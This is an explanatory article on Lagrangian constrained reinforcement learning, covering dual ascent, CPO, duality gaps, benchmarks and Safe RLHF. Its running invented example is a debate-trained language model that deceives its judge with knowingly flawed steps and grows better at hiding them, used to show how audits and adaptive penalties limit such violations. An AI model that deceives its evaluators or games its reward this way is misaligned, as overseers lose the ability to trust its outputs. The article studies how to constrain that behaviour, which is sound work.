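# Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning when violations are measured by rare audits

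## From a hand-set penalty to a limit on violations

Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the frequency of some unwanted behaviour below a stated limit. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when the behaviour occurs, and raises or lowers that penalty during training depending on whether the behaviour is more or less frequent than the limit allows. This requires measuring how often the behaviour occurs. In a simulated driving task, the computer can count every collision automatically. Other violations, such as an argument containing a step that its author knows to be wrong, are found only when somebody examines the case closely, so their frequency has to be estimated from a small number of audits.

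### Reward, policy and policy gradient

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Agents try things out, see what works, and become more likely to repeat it, according to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a suite of test environments for simulated robots. One complete attempt, such as a car journey or a debate, is an episode. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and J(π) is the average total reward the policy earns per episode. Many formulas also shrink later rewards, multiplying by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, at each step. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the field.

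In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and a training algorithm changes its behaviour by changing the network's parameters. Policy gradient algorithms estimate which small change in the parameters would raise J(π) fastest. Calculating this exactly would require averaging over every possible episode, so the algorithm collects a batch of episodes instead. It makes actions that led to better-than-usual reward more probable and actions that led to worse reward less probable, then repeats the process with a new batch. Each round is called an iteration. The algorithm tries to increase only J(π), so anything the designer wants to discourage has to be included in J(π).

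### A fixed fine and a moving target

The simplest way to discourage a behaviour is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever it occurs. OpenAI illustrates the weakness of this approach with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes an agent that receives a penalty of 100 for a collision. The agent may still choose to collide because more reward lies beyond the collision, because 100 is small compared with the other rewards, or because its learned estimate of future reward is wrong in situations it has rarely met.

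In an invented example, a developer trains a language model to win debates, and a judge's verdict determines the reward. The model takes part in 1,000 debates per iteration. It can win some debates that it would otherwise lose by inserting a step that it knows is flawed but that the judge tends to miss. A debate with such a step is a violation, and the developer's limit is 1%, or 10 violations in 1,000 debates. A careful audit can find the flawed step, but audits are expensive, and the developer can pay for only 20 per iteration.

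Let v be the violation rate, the true share of debates that contain a violation. Suppose that violating at rate v adds

Bv − 50v²

to the reward of an average debate. The number B is the gain from the first and most profitable violation. One more violation gains B − 100v, the slope of the formula, which falls as v rises because the model has already used its best openings. With B = 10 the gain reaches zero at v = 10%, and a model that pays no penalty settles there.

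Now let each violation cost a penalty λ. The model maximises Bv − 50v² − λv, and setting the slope B − 100v − λ to zero gives

v = (B − λ)/100

for any penalty between 0 and B. Above B the model stops violating. The formula has a plain reading: the model goes on violating as long as the next violation gains more than the fine. With B = 10, the penalty that produces a rate of exactly 1% is 9.

The developer sets the penalty to 9 and training continues. The model gets better at hiding flawed steps with practice, so its violations succeed more often and B rises to 12, while the penalty stays at 9.

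| B | Penalty λ | Violation rate v | Violations in 1,000 debates | Extra reward per debate, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 9 | 1% | 10 | 0.095 |
| 12 | 0 | 12% | 120 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 9 | 3% | 30 | 0.315 |
| 12 | 11 | 1% | 10 | 0.115 |

A one-fifth rise in B has tripled the violations, because the rate depends on the small difference between B and λ. The right penalty is now 11. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) makes the general point that as an agent learns to earn reward, the upward pressure on the unwanted behaviour can change, and the penalty then has to change too.

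A cautious developer might prefer to set the penalty at 50 and leave it there. This works well in the toy model, where it stops violations and loses only about a tenth of a unit of reward per debate. But the toy model leaves out auditors' mistakes. An auditor will sometimes mistake an honest error for a deliberate one, and a very large penalty then teaches the model to avoid any bold step that an auditor might misread. Rare audits make this worse. If only audited debates can incur the penalty, and a violation has a 1 in 50 chance of being penalized, then an average penalty of 9 per violation requires deducting 450 for each violation an audit finds, including false alarms.

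### What searches for the right penalty have found

The obvious remedy is to try several penalties and keep the best. Roy, Girgis and colleagues measured how well this works in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agent had to reach a goal in a small video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own penalty weight, and they tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained a separate agent on each combination of weights for 3 million steps, then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

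When the marker requirement was the only one, all seven agents met it, and many also navigated well. Adding the lava requirement gave 49 combinations of weights, two of which produced a policy that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations succeeded. In most failures, the agent either ignored a requirement because its weight was too low or gave up on the goal because the weight was too high.

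The searches are strong evidence about problems with several requirements but weaker evidence about problems with one, like the debate example. The marker requirement hardly interfered with navigation, which is why every weight satisfied it. A finer grid might also have found a combination of weights that worked for three requirements. In the same study, penalties that adapted during training were not always enough either. When Roy and colleagues used them to impose five behavioural limits at once, the agent obeyed all five but failed at the navigation task. It succeeded only after they added a requirement that it reach its goal in 99% of episodes.

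Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) tested a single requirement in supervised learning. In *Position*, which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then made the penalty adjust automatically and used the same 20 numbers to set the speed of adjustment. Fifteen of the 20 hit the target. At the target the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that met the requirement most closely.

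A finer sweep between two neighbouring weights, 1 and 2.15, might well find a good fixed penalty, as the paper acknowledges. Its argument is that the penalty weight determines which problem training solves, so a wrong weight solves the wrong problem, whereas a wrong speed of adjustment makes training slow or less effective at solving the right one. In another of the paper's tests, a search by repeated halving needed seven full training runs to find the weight that removed half of a network's parameters. In both tasks, however, the program could easily measure the constrained quantity throughout training, which a developer with 20 audits cannot do.

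Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit improves accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas others can check a limit of 1% and see when it is changed to 2%. They accept the main objection to their view, that a penalty suits a preference better because a limit draws a sharp line where the problem may have none. Avoiding deliberate deception in a debate seems to be a requirement rather than a preference, though someone still has to choose the 1% figure.

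### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

In the car example, OpenAI proposes to choose the acceptable collision rate at the start and then adjust the fine until the car meets it. The mathematical setting for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which keeps two separate accounts. One records reward. The other records cost, a number that measures the unwanted behaviour, and J_C(π) stands for the total cost of the policy's average episode. With d as the limit, the problem in the notation of Stooke and colleagues is

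maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

In the debate example, the cost of an episode is 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the violation rate v. Here d is 0.01.

A policy gradient algorithm climbs one number and has no direct way of obeying a side condition. The Lagrangian, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, folds the condition into a single expression:

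L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The expression captures the constraint if an opponent picks λ to minimise L after the policy is fixed. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy keeps within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, and the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. A policy that maximises L against this opponent therefore has the highest reward of any policy within the limit.

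Practical algorithms make the two choices in the opposite order, first fixing λ and then improving the policy against it. The term λd does not depend on the policy and can be dropped, so this step is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward at each step. The algorithms must also find the right λ, either by adjusting it gradually or by solving for it again at each policy update.

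Reversing the order is valid only if it gives the same answer. For any fixed λ, the maximum of L over policies is an upper bound on the best reward obtainable within the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses this bound to define the dual problem, which is to find the λ that makes the bound lowest. In the debate example with B = 10, the bound is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.175 at λ = 5, 0.095 at λ = 9 and 0.12 at λ = 12. The minimum is at λ = 9 and equals the reward the model earns by violating at exactly 1%. The paper's title states the general result that the lowest bound equals the true optimum in constrained reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the usual condition for such results, Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to stay strictly below the limit. The debate example meets this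 condition because a debater can avoid violations entirely.

The pair v = 1% and λ = 9 is a saddle point. Any other violation rate lowers L if the penalty stays at 9, but changing the penalty while the rate stays at 1% cannot lower L, because the bracket is zero. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes such a point as the goal of training with a multiplier.

### The multiplier as a price

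Bista calls the multiplier λ a "learned price of constraint violation". Rawat takes the exact meaning of "price" from economics. At the optimum, λ is the extra reward per unit of loosening when the limit is loosened slightly. In the debate model with B = 10, raising the limit from 1% to 1.1% permits one more violation in 1,000 debates and raises the average reward per debate from 0.095 to 0.10395. Over 1,000 debates, the gain is 8.95, close to the λ of 9. When B rises to 12, violations become more valuable, and λ for the same limit rises to 11.

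Rawat works through an example of a factory that can run on dirty or clean energy under a carbon budget. Without a budget, the best plan earns a profit of 273.0. A budget of 31.35 tons, 30% of what that plan would emit, cuts the best achievable profit to 186.4. The multiplier on the budget is 1.20, so one more ton of permitted emissions would add about 1.20 to profit. Profit and emissions are both discounted, so later days count less.

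When a limit does not bind, the right penalty is zero. Suppose that violations in the debate example gained the model little, with B = 0.5. The model would then violate in 0.5% of debates without any penalty, so neither imposing the limit of 1% nor loosening it would have any effect. In this example, the right penalty is B − 1 when B is above 1, and zero otherwise. A lemma in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that at the optimum of any CMDP, either the multiplier is zero or the policy meets the limit exactly. This property is called complementary slackness. When the constraint binds, a method that has found the right penalty therefore leaves the policy exactly at the limit, with no margin of safety. A developer who wants a margin has to build it into d.

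A fixed penalty also cannot always hold the model at a chosen violation rate. In the debate example, a penalty of 9 stops the model at 1% because each further violation gains less than the last. If the sign of the squared term were reversed, making the gain 10v + 50v², each further violation would gain more than the last. Any penalty below 60 would then make it best to violate in every debate, any penalty above 60 would make it best never to violate, and no fixed penalty would make a steady 1% the best choice. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs in a small problem with sine and cosine curves, where every penalty sends the solution to one end or the other.

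That failure is consistent with the zero-gap theorem, because the theorem allows randomised policies. At a penalty of 60, always violating and never violating are equally good, and a mixture that violates in 1% of debates meets the limit. Rawat notes that with one constraint the best policy never needs to mix more than two deterministic ones, and the optimal factory plan randomises between energy sources in one of its states. But at a penalty of 60 the mixture is only as good as either extreme, so training does not push a network towards it. In such cases, how an algorithm adjusts λ matters as much as the value it is meant to find.

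### Costs that count occurrences

The CMDP allows any cost function, but the limit d can be hard to choose when the cost is arbitrary. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work by robotics researchers who first had to train an unconstrained agent to find the typical range of costs. Roy and colleagues' own solution is the indicator cost, which is 1 when the agent shows a given behaviour at a given step and 0 otherwise.

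With an indicator cost, the limit can be stated as a frequency. The expected discounted sum of the costs equals Z times the probability of the behaviour. Here Z is the sum of the discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on over the episode, and the probability is averaged over steps using those same weights, so earlier steps count more. Dividing both sides of the constraint by Z gives a limit between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the arena, Z approaches 10 in long episodes, so a frequency of 1% corresponds to a discounted cost limit of 0.1, which is much harder to interpret. In practice the researchers measured compliance without discounting, as the plain average of the indicator over a batch of steps. They could then write their requirements directly: at most 1% of the time in lava, 10% looking away from the marker and 40% off the ground.

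The debate example uses the same method, but its limit applies to debates, while the arena's applies to time steps. The unit can greatly change what a limit means. If every episode lasts 100 steps, an agent that spends exactly one step of each episode in lava satisfies a limit of 1% of steps, even though it touches lava in every episode.

### What a limit on an average does not promise

The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d limits the average cost over all the episodes a policy might produce, not the cost of any single episode. Each debate has a cost of 0 or 1, so a model that exactly meets the 1% limit still commits about 10 violations per iteration of 1,000 debates, or about 1,000 over 100 iterations. The count also varies by chance. If each debate independently has a 1% probability of containing a violation, about four iterations in ten will have more than 10.

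Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many CMDP algorithms ensure compliance with the limit only once training has converged, so earlier policies may exceed it. They try the harder task of keeping every policy within the limit throughout learning. Their guarantee covers each policy's expected cost, so an individual run can still exceed d.

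*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter formulation, in which the total cost of an episode must stay below the limit with probability 1. For the debate model, this version of the 1% limit would forbid all violations. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) contrasts a limit on the whole episode, which suits total energy use, with a limit on the expected cost at every decision, which it describes as indispensable for avoiding accidents. Bista likewise separates expected-cost limits, which suit Lagrangian methods, from requirements that a system never enter a dangerous state, for which engineers tend to use filters that block unsafe actions before they take effect. Such a filter must recognise an unsafe action immediately, but in the debate example only a slow and costly audit can identify one.

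An average can also hide where the violations fall. Suppose 1% of the debates concern drug doses, where flawed steps are especially hard for the judge to spot. A model that deceives the judge in all of those debates and no others has a violation rate of exactly 1%, so it meets the limit. To rule it out, a developer would need a separate cost and limit for debates about drug doses.

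## Two ways to set the multiplier: gradual adjustment and re-solving at each step

In the debate example, the right penalty is 9 when B is 10 and 11 when B is 12. The developer does not know B, so the training algorithm has to find λ from rewards and measured violations alone. Dual ascent keeps a running value of λ and adjusts it a little after every batch. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new λ at each policy update without using the old one.

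### Dual ascent step by step

One iteration of dual ascent has four steps:

1. Run the current policy on a batch of episodes.
2. Average the costs in the batch to estimate J_C(π).
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(estimate − d)), where η is a step size that the developer chooses.
4. Update the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward.

Step 3 lowers the Lagrangian L by moving λ in proportion to the measured excess, and the "max" resets a negative result to zero.

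The same rule moves λ downhill on the upper bound from the dual problem, so some papers call it dual descent. For any one policy, L is a straight line in λ, and the bound at each λ is the highest of these lines, which makes the bound convex. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* gives this as the method's attraction, because the search for λ has no false minimum, however complicated the network, and involves only one number when there is one constraint.

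Suppose B = 10, η = 20 and λ starts at 0. Suppose also, for now, that the developer can count every violation and that the model adapts fully to each new λ. The model first violates in 10% of debates, which is 9 percentage points too many, so λ rises by 20 × 0.09 = 1.8. The rate falls to 8.2% and λ rises by 1.44, to 3.24. Each update removes a fifth of the remaining gap between λ and 9. After 10 updates λ is 8.0 and the rate is 2.0%, and after 20 updates they are 8.9 and 1.1%.

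Unless λ is clipped, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses, which makes dual ascent a form of integral control. With η = 20, λ rises from 0 to 9 only once the excesses add up to 9/20, or 0.45. At 1,000 debates per iteration, the model exceeds its allowance by 450 violations before λ reaches the right value. A larger η reduces that number but makes λ more sensitive to errors in the estimate.

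*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a driving and navigation study, updates λ before the policy and uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. The first step therefore depends only on whether the policy is measured as over or under the limit, not on how far. With a 1% limit and 20 audits, one violation in the first batch (a measured 5%) would raise λ by the same amount that no violations would lower it, although the measured excesses are +4 and −1 points.

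### Why the multiplier has to move slowly

Step 3 moves λ downhill on the bound only if the measured cost comes from a policy that is the best response to the current λ. Just after λ changes, the policy still reflects the old value. If λ changes again before the policy has adapted, the update corrects a problem that the previous update may already have solved. Convergence proofs avoid this by requiring λ to change so slowly that it is effectively constant while the policy adapts.

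*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* does this with shrinking step sizes. The steps for the policy and for λ must each add up to infinity, so they can cover any distance, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so noise dies away. The ratio of the λ step to the policy step must also go to zero. Steps of 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy at iteration k meet all three conditions, and by iteration 10,000 the policy's step is about 40 times as large. The method also uses a critic, a network that predicts future reward and cost from a given state. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. The λ update uses the costs observed in complete episodes, not the critic's predictions.

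With these step sizes, the procedure converges with probability 1 to a policy that meets the limit. The proof also assumes that every local minimum of the cost meets the limit. Without that assumption, a rising λ could push the policy to a local minimum where the cost is still too high. No small change improves the final policy, but it may not earn the highest possible reward.

The method's tests compared fixed and adaptive weights on six simulated robots, which had to keep average motor torque below 25%. A fixed weight of 0.1 cut one robot's torque to 14% and its reward from 2,990 to about zero, but left two others above the limit, at 28.5% and 32.8%. The adaptive weight brought torque to between 15% and 27% on all six, and the first robot kept a reward of 1,547.

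Practical programs usually keep η constant, so these proofs do not cover them. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* gives a theorem for constant η, which instead assumes that the learning algorithm nearly maximises L at every λ before λ changes. The bound then comes within a certain distance of the best achievable reward, and that distance includes a term equal to half of η times the square of the largest possible excess. In the debate example, this term is about 10 when η is 20, although the model can gain at most 0.5 from violations. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require an η of about 0.02, and the theorem would then allow for about 200,000 iterations. This guarantee is for the worst case, and the example above converged in about 20 iterations because its valley is smooth and its measurements are exact.

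### What a zero duality gap guarantees for a neural network

The zero-gap theorem applies to the set of all possible policies. Its proof uses the fact that any two policies can be mixed into a third whose visits to each state and action, and therefore its reward and cost, are a weighted average of theirs. This rules out a gap because it makes the best reward a concave function of the limit, meaning that each further loosening by the same amount adds no more reward than the last.

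A network of fixed size cannot represent every policy, and it may be unable to represent mixtures. The same paper bounds the resulting gap. Let ε be the largest error, in any state, with which the network can imitate the action probabilities of an arbitrary policy. The gap is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the sum of the largest one-step reward and λ times the largest one-step cost. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the factor ε/(1 − γ) is 1, so the gap is at most that sum. The paper acknowledges that most networks in use are not flexible enough to make ε small, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its spread.

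The paper's experiment uses a small grid with a short, unsafe bridge and a long, safe one, and requires the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the program computed the exact best route for each λ, the gap practically vanished. With a single policy gradient step between updates of λ, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, left larger gaps, and the agent failed to learn the task with the coarsest policy.

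Even when the gap is exactly zero, training with the right λ may not produce the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. If it tosses a coin at every choice, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and a bonus for each step in a region. If both bonuses are below 1, it does best to return to the base as soon as it leaves, which means spending half its time at the base. If both are above 1, it does best to enter a region and stay. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward doesn't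 favor the coin toss over any other policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for dual ascent. If λ keeps being updated, the agent's behaviour over a long period meets the limits, and its reward falls short of the best by an amount proportional to η. No single policy need meet the limits. This happens in the debate variant where each violation gains more than the last. With η = 20, the model violates in every debate for one iteration whenever λ falls below 60. That raises λ by 19.8, and the model then commits no violations for 99 iterations while λ falls by 0.2 at a time. The average is exactly 1%, but whenever the developer stops training, the resulting model either never deceives the judge or always does. The paper's remedy is to give the policy λ as an input and keep updating λ while the system is in use, which for the debater would mean paying for audits indefinitely.

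### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm meant to keep every policy during training near the limit, not just the last one. The algorithm predicts how the next update will change the cost and chooses λ so that the predicted cost does not exceed the limit.

Let x be the change in the network's parameters. From one batch, CPO estimates four things:

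- g, the slope of the reward in each parameter;
- b, the slope of the cost in each parameter;
- c, the present excess J_C(π) − d;
- H, a matrix that records how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the parameters.

It then treats reward and cost as straight lines near the current policy and solves

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the linear predictions to be reliable. It measures closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

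The network may have thousands of parameters, but the dual of this small problem has just two unknowns: λ for the cost condition and a second multiplier, κ, for the trust region. Once they are known, the step is x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ, which again follows the reward minus λ times the cost. With one constraint there is an explicit formula. Writing q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b,

λ = max(0, (r + κc)/s), where κ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) if both conditions bind.

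The ratio r/s is the penalty that cancels the reward for raising the cost. The term κc raises this penalty when the policy is over the limit and lowers it when the policy is under.

We can apply the formula to the debate example by giving the model two adjustable settings, the violation rate v (with B = 10 as before) and honest skill, which adds 1 unit of reward per unit and causes no violations. Let H be the identity matrix, and let the trust region limit each step to a total length of 0.01, so v can change by at most one percentage point per update.

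| Measured violation rate | λ | Change in skill | Change in violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.001 | +0.995 points |
| 0.4% | 8.85 | +0.008 | +0.6 points |
| 1% | 9 | +0.010 | none |
| 1.6% | 9.15 | +0.008 | −0.6 points |
| 3% | (recovery step) | none | −1 point |

With an accurate measurement, CPO reaches the limit in a single update from a violation rate of 0.4% or 1.6%, while dual ascent took 20 updates to come close. At 0%, the whole trust region lies within the limit, so λ is zero and the model takes the step that increases reward most, which is almost entirely in the direction of more violations.

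At 3%, no permitted step reaches the limit, so CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows. In every case, CPO then runs a line search, which checks the proposed policy against the batch's estimates without the straight-line approximation and shortens the step until the checks succeed.

The straight lines are only approximations, so Achiam and colleagues bound the damage they can do. Their Proposition 2 states that after an update

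J_C(π) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the coefficient of ε_C about 5,600. The largest limit in those experiments was 10. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so with that limit the bound is uninformative once ε_C is above about 0.034. The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves its problem with exact values of g, b and c, so it leaves out sampling error, the main difficulty when audits are rare.

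*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case in which the current policy already violates the constraint. The algorithm first takes the best step for reward and then moves to the nearest policy predicted to meet the limit. The bound for this case grows with the size of the existing violation.

### From the first experiments to the current benchmarks

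Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with dual ascent, using the same trust region for both, on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit throughout training, and almost exactly at it for the simplest robot. Dual ascent usually finished within the limit but exceeded it along the way. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The penalty needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than dual ascent increased λ, and the cost spiked. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the simplest robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

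The result did not hold up on harder tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), published when OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, tested CPO against dual ascent combined with two standard policy gradient algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The tests used 18 environments, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The figures below are averages at the end of training, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

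| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with dual ascent | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with dual ascent | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Dual ascent removed about 98% of the excess cost and CPO about 40%. CPO earned more reward, but largely by violating the limit. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to its approximation errors and say that their finding contradicts the 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues. But with a four-legged robot, dual ascent met the limit mainly because the robot did very little, and it earned between 0% and 5% of the unconstrained reward.

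Ray and colleagues tested CPO without the failure predictor that was used in most of the tasks when CPO was first published in 2017. The predictor was a network that estimated the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and this probability was added to the cost. In the original experiments, CPO came close to satisfying the constraints even without the predictor, so leaving it out probably does not explain the whole difference.

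Recent comparisons are more even. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran both methods on walking and navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, again with a limit of 25. On two walking tasks, CPO finished with costs of 19.6 and 18.3, well within the limit, while PPO with dual ascent finished near it, at 24.3 and 25.5, and earned slightly more reward. On a button-pressing task with a car, CPO reached a cost of 33.3 and dual ascent 25.8. On a one-legged hopping task, CPO earned more than twice the reward but exceeded the limit, at 28.1, while dual ascent stayed within it. *SteinGate* (2026) also reports that CPO earns fairly high rewards on four tasks while its cost stays near or above the limit for much of training.

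*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) compared algorithms on industrial planning problems instead of robot tasks. TRPO with dual ascent often had one of the best trade-offs between reward and violations, but no algorithm was best on both. Researchers still use the two older methods as baselines for new ones, as in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026). The evidence favours dual ascent for enforcing a limit on navigation tasks, but otherwise there is no clear winner. In the robot benchmarks, however, the simulator reports the cost of every step, and a single batch in Safety Gym contains at least 30,000 steps.

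### When a batch contains no violation

A developer with 20 audits can measure a rate of 0%, 5% or 10%, but never 1%. Dual ascent with η = 20 lowers λ by 0.2 after a batch with no finding and raises it by 0.8 after a batch with one. If λ was 9, a batch with no finding lowers it only to 8.8, which preserves nearly all of the effect of earlier audits. As long as λ stays clear of zero, its average change per batch is 20(v − 0.01), where v is the true violation rate, however few audits there are. It therefore has no tendency to drift when v is 1%.

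CPO computes λ from the current batch alone. After an empty batch, the measured excess is −1 point, and because every audited cost is zero, the estimated cost slope b is zero too. The constraint drops out of the problem, λ is zero, and the model takes a full step to increase reward. The line search doesn't prevent this, because it reweights the costs in the same batch, which are all zero. After a batch with a single finding, the measured rate is 5%, which is too high to bring within the limit in one step, so CPO takes a recovery step. The cases in the middle rows of the table, where the formula balances reward against cost, never occur.

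At a true rate of 1%, about four batches in five are empty, so steps up far outnumber steps down. In the two-setting example, steps up and steps down balance only when half the batches are empty, which happens at a violation rate of 3.4%, more than three times the limit. This calculation favors CPO because it assumes that a single finding is enough to identify the right direction for the recovery step. A smaller trust region would not help because it shortens the steps in both directions equally.

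An empty batch is a smaller problem for dual ascent than for CPO. Dual ascent's policy update subtracts λ times the cost, so when every recorded cost is zero, the model trains on reward alone for that iteration, whatever λ is. The stored λ takes effect when an audit next finds a violation, which then receives the full penalty, scaled up to account for unaudited debates. Over many small updates, the penalty terms average out correctly because each is proportional to the costs found. CPO's errors do not cancel in the same way because its steps are not proportional to those costs.

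A cost critic can carry information from one batch to the next because its parameters persist. It can supply a cost slope even when the current batch has no violations, provided it evaluates the states an action leads to. If the algorithm only subtracts the critic's prediction from the observed cost as a baseline, the prediction's effect on the slope averages to zero. Achiam and colleagues found that they had to rely partly on the critic for their more complex robots, because the observed costs alone exaggerated the cost slope and led to unsafe steps. Whether to use a critic is not settled. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims for no violations at all, tests its algorithm with and without a learned critic and uses the version without one for its main results.

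CPO needs an accurate estimate of the excess as well as a correct slope. The first row of the table assumes a correct slope, but λ is still zero because the excess is measured from the current batch. The failure predictor of 2017 also corrected the excess, since its predicted probabilities counted as cost even when nothing unsafe had happened. It learned from batches of 50,000 to 100,000 steps with every unsafe state labelled. At a violation rate of 1%, a predictor trained on 20 audited debates per iteration would receive about one example of a violation every five iterations.

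## Safe RLHF: an adaptive multiplier in language-model training

Twenty audits per iteration are too few to train a predictor of violations during learning, but a developer can collect the examples beforehand. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this for a language model in *Safe RLHF*. They paid people to label tens of thousands of responses, trained a cost model on the labels, and used it to score every response during reinforcement learning. A multiplier that depends on the average score sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness.

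Safe RLHF adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chatbots. In ordinary RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Annotators who give a single preference between two responses must weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so annotators will disagree about which response is better overall.

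Safe RLHF therefore has annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately. They first mark each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They then rank the two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the judgments raised agreement between annotators from 61.7% for a single overall preference to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, though they still disagreed about safety in about a third of cases.

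The team collected about 30,000 pairs of responses in each of three rounds. Annotation cost about $70,000.

### The cost model and its zero point

An ordinary reward model is trained only on comparisons. The training method assumes that annotators prefer one response to another with probability σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Adding 100 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. This doesn't matter if the aim is to raise the score, but setting a limit on the score requires a fixed zero.

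The cost model gets its zero from the safety labels. Let C(y) be its score for response y, and take a pair in which annotators judged y₁ more harmful than y₂. The pair's contribution to the loss, which training minimises, is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term rewards the correct ranking. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. An unsafe response that scores +2, for example, adds 0.13 to the loss through its label term, and one that scores −2 adds 2.13. Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border of safety and has a cost of zero.

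Without the label terms, the cost model's scores matched only 55.4% of the safety labels in a test set. With them, the cost models for the three rounds classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses correctly. A unified model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% correctly, but ranked only 70.4% of pairs correctly by harmfulness. The rankings seem to matter, because training against the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier reduced harm much less than training against the cost model.

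### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues start with a strict constraint, C(y) ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they replace it with a limit on the average score, J_C ≤ d. They set d to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

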